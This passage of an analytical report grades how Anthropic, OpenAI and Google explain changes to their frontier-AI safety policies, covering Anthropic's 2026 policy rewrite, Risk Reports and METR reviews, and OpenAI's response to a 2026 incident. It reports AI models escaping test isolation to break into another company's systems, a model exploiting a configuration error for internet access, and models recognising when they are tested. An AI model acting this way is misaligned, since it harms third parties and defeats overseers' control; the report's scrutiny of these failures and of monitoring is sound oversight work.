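| Anthropic 2.1, split | A model that replaces junior researchers without dramatic acceleration, for security only | Not stated | Partly |
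| Anthropic 3.0, entry-level threshold dropped | A model that replaces junior researchers | Probably, if the quotation about Opus 4.6 is accurate | Not in the log |
| Anthropic 3.1, new baseline | Different cases in each direction | Not stated | No |
| Anthropic 3.4, second baseline | Flat progress that would be slower without AI | Disputed | Yes |
| OpenAI 2, split | A model that can copy itself but not speed up research | Not at Critical | Partly |
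| Google 3.1, merger | A model that evades monitoring but can't speed up research | Not stated | No |

Dropping the entry-level threshold looks worse on these checks than the July rewording, which Anthropic explained in more detail. But the change removed fewer obligations than the table might suggest. Anthropic already had the ASL-3 security that AI R&D-4 required, and its Risk Reports must now cover sabotage by misaligned models, which the written case required at that threshold would have addressed. Still, a dated report that Anthropic can revise differs from a threshold that requires a convincing case once a model reaches it.

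The July rewording affected other duties. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", so Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it. Crossing the threshold can also trigger Anthropic's commitments about competitors, including a promise to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research anyway, which limited the effect of any delay.

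Hindsight can also make the timing look more suspicious than it was. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had better information than either, and it could have addressed the suspicion in July by stating whether its current models met the test in version 3.1. It had made a similar comparison for its biological threshold in May.

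## Judging a full rewrite: Anthropic's policy of February 2026

Comparing two wordings of a threshold works only if the old and new policies have the same structure. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, is structured differently from version 2.2. In the log, Anthropic calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a post for a summary and the reasons. A text-comparison program would mark almost every line as new, so it wouldn't help readers find what the company has stopped promising.

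### Tracing each old commitment

A reader can compare the two policies by what each passage does instead of by its wording.

1. List the old policy's commitments and threat scenarios one by one, including any in footnotes and old log entries.
2. For each, look for the passage in the new policy that does the same job, whatever its name.
3. Check who has to act. If "we will" has become "a developer should", the text has survived but the promise has not.
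4. Mark the items that have no successor, then list the new items that have no predecessor.

Version 3.0 reprints Anthropic's earlier log entries, so the most important old promise is easy to find. The entry for version 2.0 describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The body of version 3.0 contains no such general commitment.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, Williams and Freund trace most of the other items in the table, but they don't mention the old trigger for testing or the promise to reconsider thresholds.

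| Old policy | Version 3.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all close competitors have stronger safeguards | Now conditional |
| ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical misuse | Maintain or improve them | Kept |
| ASL-4 security, against state-level thieves | Roughly RAND's level 4, for the whole industry | Now a recommendation |
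| Safeguards specified two levels ahead | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, for the whole industry | Now a recommendation |
| Full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months, with updates for some new models | Replaced |
| Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards are upgraded | – | No successor |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | – | No successor |
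| Cyber operations, under "active assessment" | – | No successor |
| Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for staff to report violations | Same | Kept |

The main additions are a threshold for sabotage by AI models, the Risk Reports, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. It promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. It also keeps old Roadmaps online, so outsiders can check whether it has lowered any goals.

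Anthropic gave up promises about future, more capable models but, as Williams and Freund point out, did not lower any safeguard it already had in place. The linked post describes the new commitments as "more realistic" but doesn't use the word "pause". Its readers would have to infer that Anthropic had dropped its best-known promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called this the biggest change.

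### Changed beliefs and changed promises

A company can weaken a promise because it now thinks a threat is smaller, or because it is no longer willing to deal with the threat alone. It needs evidence about the threat itself only in the first case.

Version 3.0 puts Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry in adjacent columns, which makes it fairly easy to distinguish a change in its view of the threat from a change in its commitments. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it still recommends security close to RAND's level 4, and it recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such models includes security projects and central logs but doesn't guarantee any particular level of protection. Anthropic therefore still considers the threat serious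 enough to need these safeguards, but no longer promises to have them.

Anthropic justifies the move from fixed lists of controls to arguments by saying that listing controls for future models proved "overly rigid", and that it can't yet say in much detail which tests or safeguards will be needed. That is plausible for models nobody has built. But Anthropic also admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. Arguments are also harder for outsiders to check than listed controls, because judging an argument requires access to the evidence behind it.

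Some of the changes do concern beliefs about threats. The new sabotage threshold covers models that companies rely on heavily and that could, for instance, manipulate how their successors are trained. Four months earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated this risk from Anthropic's deployed models as very low but not fully negligible. A link to that report would have let readers trace the reason for the new threshold.

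Anthropic gave no explanation for dropping radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations. Williams and Freund guess that it may now think these risks are unlikely to be catastrophic. The collective action argument can't explain the omission, because Anthropic could have kept the threats in the industry column without any disadvantage to itself. For these changes, both the log and the post get the lowest grade.

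### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic bases the main change on a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on all the leading developers. If one developer paused development to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

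This argument depends first on what competitors would do. Anthropic writes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It cites nothing about any competitor's plans. In the linked post, Anthropic even counts as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies added classifiers against biological weapons. These examples show that competitors will copy affordable measures, but not what a competitor would do if Anthropic stopped training models for a year.

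A second premise is that the world would be worse off if Anthropic fell behind. This is true only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it, and if its safety work depends on having one of the best models. Both may be true, but the company's view of its own importance isn't evidence for either. Evidence for the second could include, for example, safety research that Anthropic was able to do only because it had one of the best models.

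Anthropic offers more support for the claim that a pause would not persuade anyone else to stop. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alert governments and other companies, but found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The post describes the trial without linking to it, so this premise gets the grade "evidence described".

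Anthropic quotes only one source, RAND's report on protecting model weights, which says that its highest security level, level 5, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Readers can check this evidence, but it doesn't quite fit the change. It supports dropping any promise to reach level 5, whereas Williams and Freund identify the old ASL-4 standard with level 4, which Anthropic also recommends to the industry. Anthropic needed to show that it could not reach level 4 in time, but it gave no estimate of the time or cost.

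The post also blames slow government action and a political climate that favors competitiveness. This fairly describes US federal policy in early 2026, but the post also mentions the laws in California, New York and the EU that now require safety frameworks. These laws only partly weaken the argument, because none of them makes a developer pause.

### Why the old escape clause was not enough

The old policy already allowed for competitors who continued development. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception. If another developer passed
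one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 describes the old policy as committing Anthropic to safeguards "without regard to" what other developers did. That leaves out the escape clause and makes the old policy sound less flexible than it was. Anthropic could have used the clause if competitors raced ahead, so the collective action problem doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic needed to rewrite the policy before that happened.

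Williams and Freund give a better reason. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Using the escape clause would have given it a similar incentive to argue that it was adding little to the risk. A company's risk reports may be less reliable when it is penalized for reporting danger.

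Karnofsky wrote that he felt enormous pressure inside the company to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. He credited the old policy with getting many teams to work together on defenses against jailbreaks, because the goal was hard but achievable. The goals for the next level seemed so far out of reach that staff could either gamble on unlikely projects or make small improvements and hope they wouldn't need the rest. He saw no plausible way to resist state-backed thieves within about two years without something close to a pause.

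His account is more useful than the official post for judging the change, because he describes harm the old policy was already doing. But outsiders can't check it, because he gave no example of an assessment that came under pressure. An example would have let readers see whether the problem lay in the policy or in how Anthropic applied it.

The two accounts also differ on the cause. The company's post gives the political climate as one of three reasons for restructuring the policy. Karnofsky wrote that poor prospects for regulation were not new, and that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so much of the experience the post describes came after he had decided. He considered both accounts honest and explained that people at Anthropic had understood the policy's purpose differently from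 the start. A change note for a rewrite could record such differences, because readers otherwise tend to assume that a company has one reason.

### Objections and replies

The angriest criticism was about the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who had earlier questioned whether Anthropic was secure against cloud companies' staff, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He said they had also told him to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. He therefore saw the rewrite as a broken promise. He also recalled repeatedly warning them that no company moving at Anthropic's speed could keep out state-backed hackers, and being told that he didn't understand security. If he is right, Anthropic could have known in 2024 much of what it cited in 2026 as a reason for the rewrite.

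Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments Habryka had quoted, replied that he had been describing the policy's conditions for pausing, not promising that Anthropic would never revise it. He added that such policies were always supposed to work by becoming regulation, which now looked very unlikely. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He compared this to a website operator that promises never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them.

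Anthropic reserved the right to revise its policy and followed its published procedure for doing so. But readers of a safety policy need to know how firm each promise is, and Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone. He objected to treating every loosened commitment as dishonorable, arguing that this makes companies afraid to fix mistakes. The new policy may be better than the old one, even though Anthropic let people rely on the old one too much.

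Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an open admission of this to a promise it would break under pressure. But they thought that without the promise, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was real, because it would have hurt Anthropic. They thought a Risk Report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended a release wouldn't attract the same attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

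Their best suggestion is that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if, as it argues, only collective action can make AI safe. It could also have promised things that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

That criticism continued into the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Encode's Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among nine decisions that made him question what the company stood for. Another was a draft bill, shared with Congress, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility and accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards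 and a delay to its Mythos model.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) attacked the premise that a careful company should stay in the race. He argued that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make this necessary, though he did not claim to know whether building it for that reason is moral. His argument means that readers should judge the rewrite partly by what Anthropic does to make a joint pause possible, but it doesn't refute the case against a unilateral pause.

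Events in 2026 give some support to each side. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Anthropic could evidently slow down without a binding promise, as Karnofsky had argued. But a major competitor slowed down too, which is some evidence against assuming that others would race ahead. Slowing one kind of training is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, though, so the episode is only weak evidence for either side.

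### Evidence in the Risk Reports

Change notes rarely include evidence, but Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that are supposed to provide a lot of it. The reports must include the threat models, test results, and an overall assessment of the risk. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

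Anthropic's August 2026 report covers the new AI research threshold, changes to the novel-weapons threshold, and changes to the company's rules on report dates, redactions and governance. The new thresholds appear in the same document as evidence about current models.

Anthropic also used the report to disclose its own failures. It raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other problems, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. None of this would appear in a list of edits to the policy, but it matters for judging the policy, because Anthropic's commitment to maintain its ASL-3 protections is worth less if a classifier can fail for months without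 anyone noticing.

The misalignment section makes three claims that a critic can dispute separately. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment. If the first claim is strong enough, the overall risk can be low even if the other two are weak.

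METR's reviewers came close to that position. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or to Anthropic's success in training its models to behave well. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

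The reason for the agreement, the models' limited ability, matters more than the agreement itself because it will stop being reassuring as models improve. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the case against sabotage could at first "rely heavily on capability limitations" and would later need monitoring and evidence about how models tend to behave. METR judged that the evidence for that later case was not ready and that the public version made one part of it look stronger than it was.

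The review had limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Version 3.0 gives reviewers more freedom in the reviews it requires, where only confidentiality limits what they may publish. But it requires a review only when a report on a "highly capable" model is heavily redacted. Otherwise, Anthropic can choose whether to have a review and on what terms.

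Anthropic has chosen to have several outside reviews, and they have become more critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, found problems in the report's reasoning, and warned that the model's ability to tell when it was being tested weakened the evidence that it was well behaved. In its review of the February Risk Report, METR noted that Anthropic's tests of AI research ability had become too easy, so Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR expected Anthropic to revise both 2026 reports, and reviewed the planned changes as well as the originals.

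None of the change notes from Anthropic's log described so far has been reviewed this way. The reviews show which premises an argument depends on and how much evidence supports them, which readers usually can't learn from a change note. The same method would work for a rewrite if Anthropic gave reviewers the old policy, the new one and the internal evidence for the changes.

The pilot report is also some evidence that Anthropic could have gotten these benefits without dropping its promise, since Bowman and colleagues, including Karnofsky, wrote it while the old policy was in force. Karnofsky answered that regular reports under that policy would have come under constant pressure to place models below the thresholds. He may be right, but Anthropic did publish a report and allow an outside review under the same policy in 2025.

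The main reason for the rewrite, the argument against pausing unilaterally, depends on what competitors would do. Even a very good Risk Report may not test that argument, because it mostly covers Anthropic's own models and safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must compare its abilities and safeguards with competitors' only if it finds that the industry's overall risk is high and uses competitors' behavior to justify going ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. Anthropic doesn't have to publish any evidence that competitors would keep going if it stopped until it is already relying on that claim to justify a dangerous model.

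## Judging changes made after an incident: OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI began changing its safety rules in the summer of 2026 in response to events that had already happened, whereas Anthropic rewrote its policy to prepare for a situation that it said had not yet arisen. An incident can supply stronger evidence than most change notes contain. It also pressures a company to act quickly and defend its earlier conduct, so readers need to know which decisions the evidence supports and when the company made them.

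### What version 2 promised

If a model reaches a Critical threshold, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches the threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

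OpenAI described its standards for the High level in an appendix but left the standard for the Critical level for later. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Although OpenAI had not committed to that update, it would have been the natural place to write the missing standard, before OpenAI had a model whose release depended on it.

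### The sequence of events

In July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. A few weeks later, OpenAI began to suspect that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the incident, had Critical capability in cybersecurity.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
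|---|---|
| July to August | Paused some training of its most capable models for two weeks after the incident |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| August 18 | Described the slowdown and its new monitoring, and said it would "evolve" the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
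| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Dated the model's system card, around the time of release |
| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again |
| September 28 | Published early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs |
| November 18 | Described its safeguards from training to release |

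The August 7 entry comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reported the release on September 4. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* gives the dates of the second pause.

### Still no version 3

Press reports made the coming revision sound more definite than OpenAI did. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) wrote that the company was rewriting a framework that no longer fit its systems. OpenAI's only written commitment, in a post that day, was to "evolve" the framework. Constantin's stronger wording may reflect what executives told reporters. Constantin also dated most of the framework to December 2023, although version 2 had replaced the risk levels and several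 categories in 2025.

OpenAI had published no version 3 by early December. Its *Safety* page lists no new framework among posts from October 7 to November 9. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, still groups results by Tracked Category and by the High and Critical levels.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, is the nearest thing to an interim standard. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The "initial guidelines" cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misaligned behavior. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices, so the guidelines don't replace the rule on halting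 development.

Neither these guidelines nor OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the November 18 account, has a section that logs changes from version 2. The framework's latest change log is still the one from April 2025. The GPT-6.2 system card has its own change log and a section on threat modeling, so anyone tracking OpenAI's threat models now has to compare system cards too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card's material on AI self-improvement.

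### From outside attackers to the model itself

The main change in OpenAI's threat model concerns models that act beyond their limits while the company is still training or testing them. The table shows how much each document covers this threat and the older one, people misusing a model.

| Document | People misusing the model | The model acting beyond its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2, April 2025 | The main threat | A risk at High if the model also has long-range autonomy, with safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" |
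| August 7 post | Stronger tests of safeguards for release | Monitoring of all Astra agents, including in training and evaluation |
| August 18 post | In the background | The main subject |
| September 1 post | One of two pathways to severe harm | The other pathway, both in development and after release |
| November 18 account | Tests of protections before release | Isolation and monitoring from the research stage on |

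OpenAI had already considered that a model could be dangerous inside the company. In version 2, it warned that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI's May 2026 compliance document also listed loss of control as a risk.

OpenAI changed its view of where the danger lies. On August 18, the company disclosed that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it "considered the highest-risk workloads". The monitoring did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. Constantin reported that the model that escaped was not monitored, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

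OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as "Sol". This appears to refer to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, not Critical. The requirement therefore covers High models whether or not they have long-range autonomy, which goes further than OpenAI's position in its dispute with the Midas Project. The wording that caused the dispute is still in version 2, and OpenAI didn't mention the dispute in its August post.

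By November, OpenAI had also tied more of its safeguards to stages of development. EconoTimes reported that models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before release. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape. Version 2 ties most safeguards to a capability threshold, so a model that evaluators wrongly placed below the threshold might not get them. Safeguards that apply at every stage are less vulnerable to this kind of error, which Pachocki described.

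### What the incident showed and what it did not

The July incident showed that models OpenAI was testing could get past its isolation and harm another company without anyone instructing them to. One such case is enough to refute the idea that tests are safe because the models are isolated, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen or how well any new safeguard would work.

OpenAI and others have connected the incident with several decisions, and it supports some of them much better than others.

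| Decision or claim | Support from the incident | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor tests as well as deployments | Strong | Evidence that the monitors work |
| Don't rely on isolation alone | Strong | – |
| Designate Astra as Critical | None, as Astra was not involved | Tests of Astra |
| Release Astra with new safeguards | Weak | Tests of those safeguards |
| Set stronger standards for the whole industry | Partial | Evidence about other developers |
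| Give defenders wider access to advanced AI | Weak | A comparison of the benefits with the risk of misuse |

OpenAI mostly kept the designation of Astra separate from the incident. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of the ability to exploit known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

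This evidence is directly relevant to the threshold, but it comes mostly from browsers and one operating system. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence was enough, and chose the stricter classification. It restated the threshold almost word for word from version 2, so it did not redefine Critical before applying it. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that no earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

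Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards it already used for released models would have prevented the incident. If so, the weakness was too little protection during testing. This is a reason to extend safeguards to tests, but not to change the rules for released models. Those changes need support from evidence about Astra's greater abilities.

The policy proposals go furthest beyond the evidence. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the company's investigations as showing "why stronger safety and cybersecurity standards are needed across the industry" and called for giving defenders access to advanced AI. Wider access may be good policy, but an accident in OpenAI's own tests can't show whether it would help defenders more than attackers.

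The second pause partly tests the revised approach. According to EconoTimes, the pause began after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. Isolation had failed again, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large training run under new requirements, but this time the monitoring worked. The episode supports OpenAI's decision to use several layers of protection and suggests that the August requirements had not solved the isolation problem.

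The August 18 post earns the grade "evidence described" for its explanation of the changed threat model. OpenAI named the incident and the gap in its monitoring but gave few details, and promised a technical report within weeks. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, dated August 26. Readers therefore had a source to consult eight days after the announcement, so the grade for a change made in a hurry should include a date.

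### Did OpenAI follow the rule on halting?

Whether the duty to halt applied depends partly on when a model "reaches" a Critical threshold. On August 7, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached one. It announced a firm finding on September 1. On a literal reading, the duty may not have applied before then. But OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence, and on August 7 it said it was applying to Astra the same principle it had used when its models approached the High threshold in biology. By that standard, Astra should have counted as Critical as soon as OpenAI could not rule it out.

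Whether OpenAI complied with version 2 also depends on what counts as having "specified" the safeguards. OpenAI paused the Astra activities that fell short of its new security controls and let others continue. This would comply with version 2 if those controls were the missing Critical standard, but OpenAI didn't call them that. On August 18, it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements in the weeks since the incident, and that many Astra workloads were still paused.

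On September 1, OpenAI published a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. It sets goals, such as rapidly detecting and containing misaligned actions, but does not list controls that an outsider could check. The rule requires OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it, so a complete version may exist inside the company.

The most important date for this question is August 28, when OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical, but it didn't say when it had reached that conclusion. If it had done so before the restart, the restart was consistent with version 2 only if the Critical standard was complete. OpenAI says it restarted the run after the new safety and security requirements were in place. That is a reasonable defense, but readers can't check it without seeing the requirements and knowing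 when OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI's August and September posts also don't mention the Safety Advisory Group. The group may have reviewed Astra's safeguards, but readers can't tell from the posts who decided that development could continue.

There is good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported another delay in late September, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. OpenAI spent money and time on these measures, which makes it harder to dismiss the new threat model as public relations. But this caution doesn't show that OpenAI followed its written rule.

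More than a year earlier, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman had praised version 2 for covering misalignment during internal deployment, but called its proposed safeguards against misalignment "quite concerning/inadequate". He also objected that OpenAI had not stated how much assurance its safeguards had to provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

When OpenAI released Astra, it used version 2's phrase, saying the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests of attempts to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other layers of protection for requests the model doesn't refuse, but version 2 contains no figure or method for deciding whether all the layers together are enough.

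OpenAI also checks the model's written reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorized behavior. InfoQ points out that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decline in how well monitors can use that reasoning. The card discusses the subject at length and includes an outside evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. In a simulation based on the July incident, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried in 56% of tests. These results are encouraging, but they come from a few test situations, and the decline in monitoring matters most if the model behaves differently elsewhere.

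OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it did not. There is a case for waiting, because rules written in the weeks after an accident may fit that accident too closely. OpenAI expects its September guidelines to change as it learns more. But in the almost sixteen months between version 2 and its first warning about Astra, it could have published a provisional Critical standard, then revised it after the incident. Instead, it had to decide what was good enough when a model was already finished and awaiting release.

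### Four checks on timing

Readers can apply the same checks to any revision that a company makes near an incident or a release.

1. Find the date of the evidence. A company can only have relied on what it knew when it decided. The September breach of isolation is now evidence for monitoring tests, but it can't have been a reason for the August decision.
2. Find the date of the decision. If a company gives only the date of an announcement, readers can't tell whether it decided before or after an important step, such as restarting training.
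3. Find the date of publication. Until then, outsiders may rely on an outdated description of what the company does.
4. Find out which rule applied in between, and whether the company would have had to act differently under it.

| Change | Evidence | Decision | Publication | Rule in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of tests that use tools | July incident | After the incident, no exact date | August 18 | Version 2, which did not clearly cover tests |
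| Astra possibly Critical | Tests in early August | August 6 or 7 | August 7 | Version 2, with the duty to halt in dispute |
| Restart of the large run | New requirements, not published in full | By August 28 | September 1 | Version 2, with the duty to halt in dispute |
| Astra designated Critical | Further tests in August | Not stated | September 1 | Version 2, with the duty to halt in dispute |
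| Safeguards sufficient for release | Tests, with details in the September 3 system card | By September 1 | September 1 | Version 2, with no stated level of assurance |

It is unclear whether OpenAI reached its conclusion on August 6 or 7. On August 7 it wrote that it had done so "last night", but in its later post it gave the date as August 7. The difference doesn't matter here, but it would if OpenAI had started a training run or released a model on the morning of August 7.

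A company may have a legitimate reason to delay publishing a decision, such as needing to fix a security weakness before describing it, but it should still be able to give the earlier dates afterward. The order of events can't establish a motive. OpenAI published its November account in the same week that California sued it, so the account may have served partly as a defense, but it also disclosed a new failure of isolation.

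OpenAI changed its conduct without changing its policy, so readers have to compare the policy with what the company did. In Anthropic's case they can compare the old and new texts, because the company narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

If OpenAI publishes a version 3, the first thing to check is its rule for models that reach Critical. A rule that allows development to continue wherever the work meets certain security controls would match what OpenAI did in August 2026, but it would be weaker than a rule that halts all development until a Critical standard exists. OpenAI would need to log it as a change in substance, even if it believes version 2 always allowed such work.

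## Counting how many change notes give reasons and evidence

The changes judged so far are among the most disputed ones, so they can't show how often companies explain an ordinary change. A count of every entry in the three main change logs gives a better idea. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google logged 47 changes between October 2024 and July 2026. They gave a reason for 26 of them. Only two of those 26 entries describe a finding or experience, and none cites a source that a reader could consult.

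### How the count works

The entries come from version 2 of OpenAI's framework, versions 2.0 to 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, and version 3.1 of Google's framework. There seem to be no later versions. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic listed 3.4 as current. Google DeepMind listed 3.1 as its latest version in July, and OpenAI had published no version 3 by early December.

Each item that a company numbered, bulleted or put under its own heading counts as one entry, even if it covers several changes. OpenAI's fourth entry counts once, although it covers both dropping persuasion and moving nuclear risk. If a log isn't divided into items, each change counts separately. Anthropic's log for version 3.2 counts as three entries because its one sentence describes giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust two powers and a right to regular briefings. The count leaves out first versions, bare dates, and unnumbered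 remarks about typos and style.

One coder classified every entry by these rules:

- **Kind.** An entry concerns the threat model if it deals with the harms, attackers or capability levels that a policy covers, or the basis for choosing them. Everything else is procedure.
- **Effect.** This depends on the log's wording alone. More discretion for the company counts as looser.
- **Grade.** Only the words in the log count, not the pages it links to. A stated purpose is a reason if it adds something to the description of the change. Calling a change a clarification is not a reason.
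- **Evidence.** The company must report something it found or experienced that bears on the change. A plain statement of fact is not enough.

### The totals

| Grade | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 4 (33%) | 12 (41%) | 5 (83%) | 21 (45%) |
| Reason only | 8 (67%) | 15 (52%) | 1 (17%) | 24 (51%) |
| Evidence described | 0 | 2 (7%) | 0 | 2 (4%) |
| Evidence traceable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
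| Entries | 12 | 29 | 6 | 47 |

Google's log does worst, but three of its five entries without a reason only announce more detail, a description of governance and a glossary.

Both entries with evidence come from Anthropic's version 2.0, so none of the three companies has described a finding in its log since October 2024. Anthropic has also given reasons less often, for 12 of 14 entries up to May 2025 but only 5 of 15 in 2026. This is partly because many of the 2026 changes were small and Anthropic put its reasons for version 3.0 in a separate post.

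| Type of entry | Entries | No reason | Reason only | Evidence described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 17 | 5 (29%) | 12 (71%) | 0 |
| Procedure | 30 | 16 (53%) | 12 (40%) | 2 (7%) |
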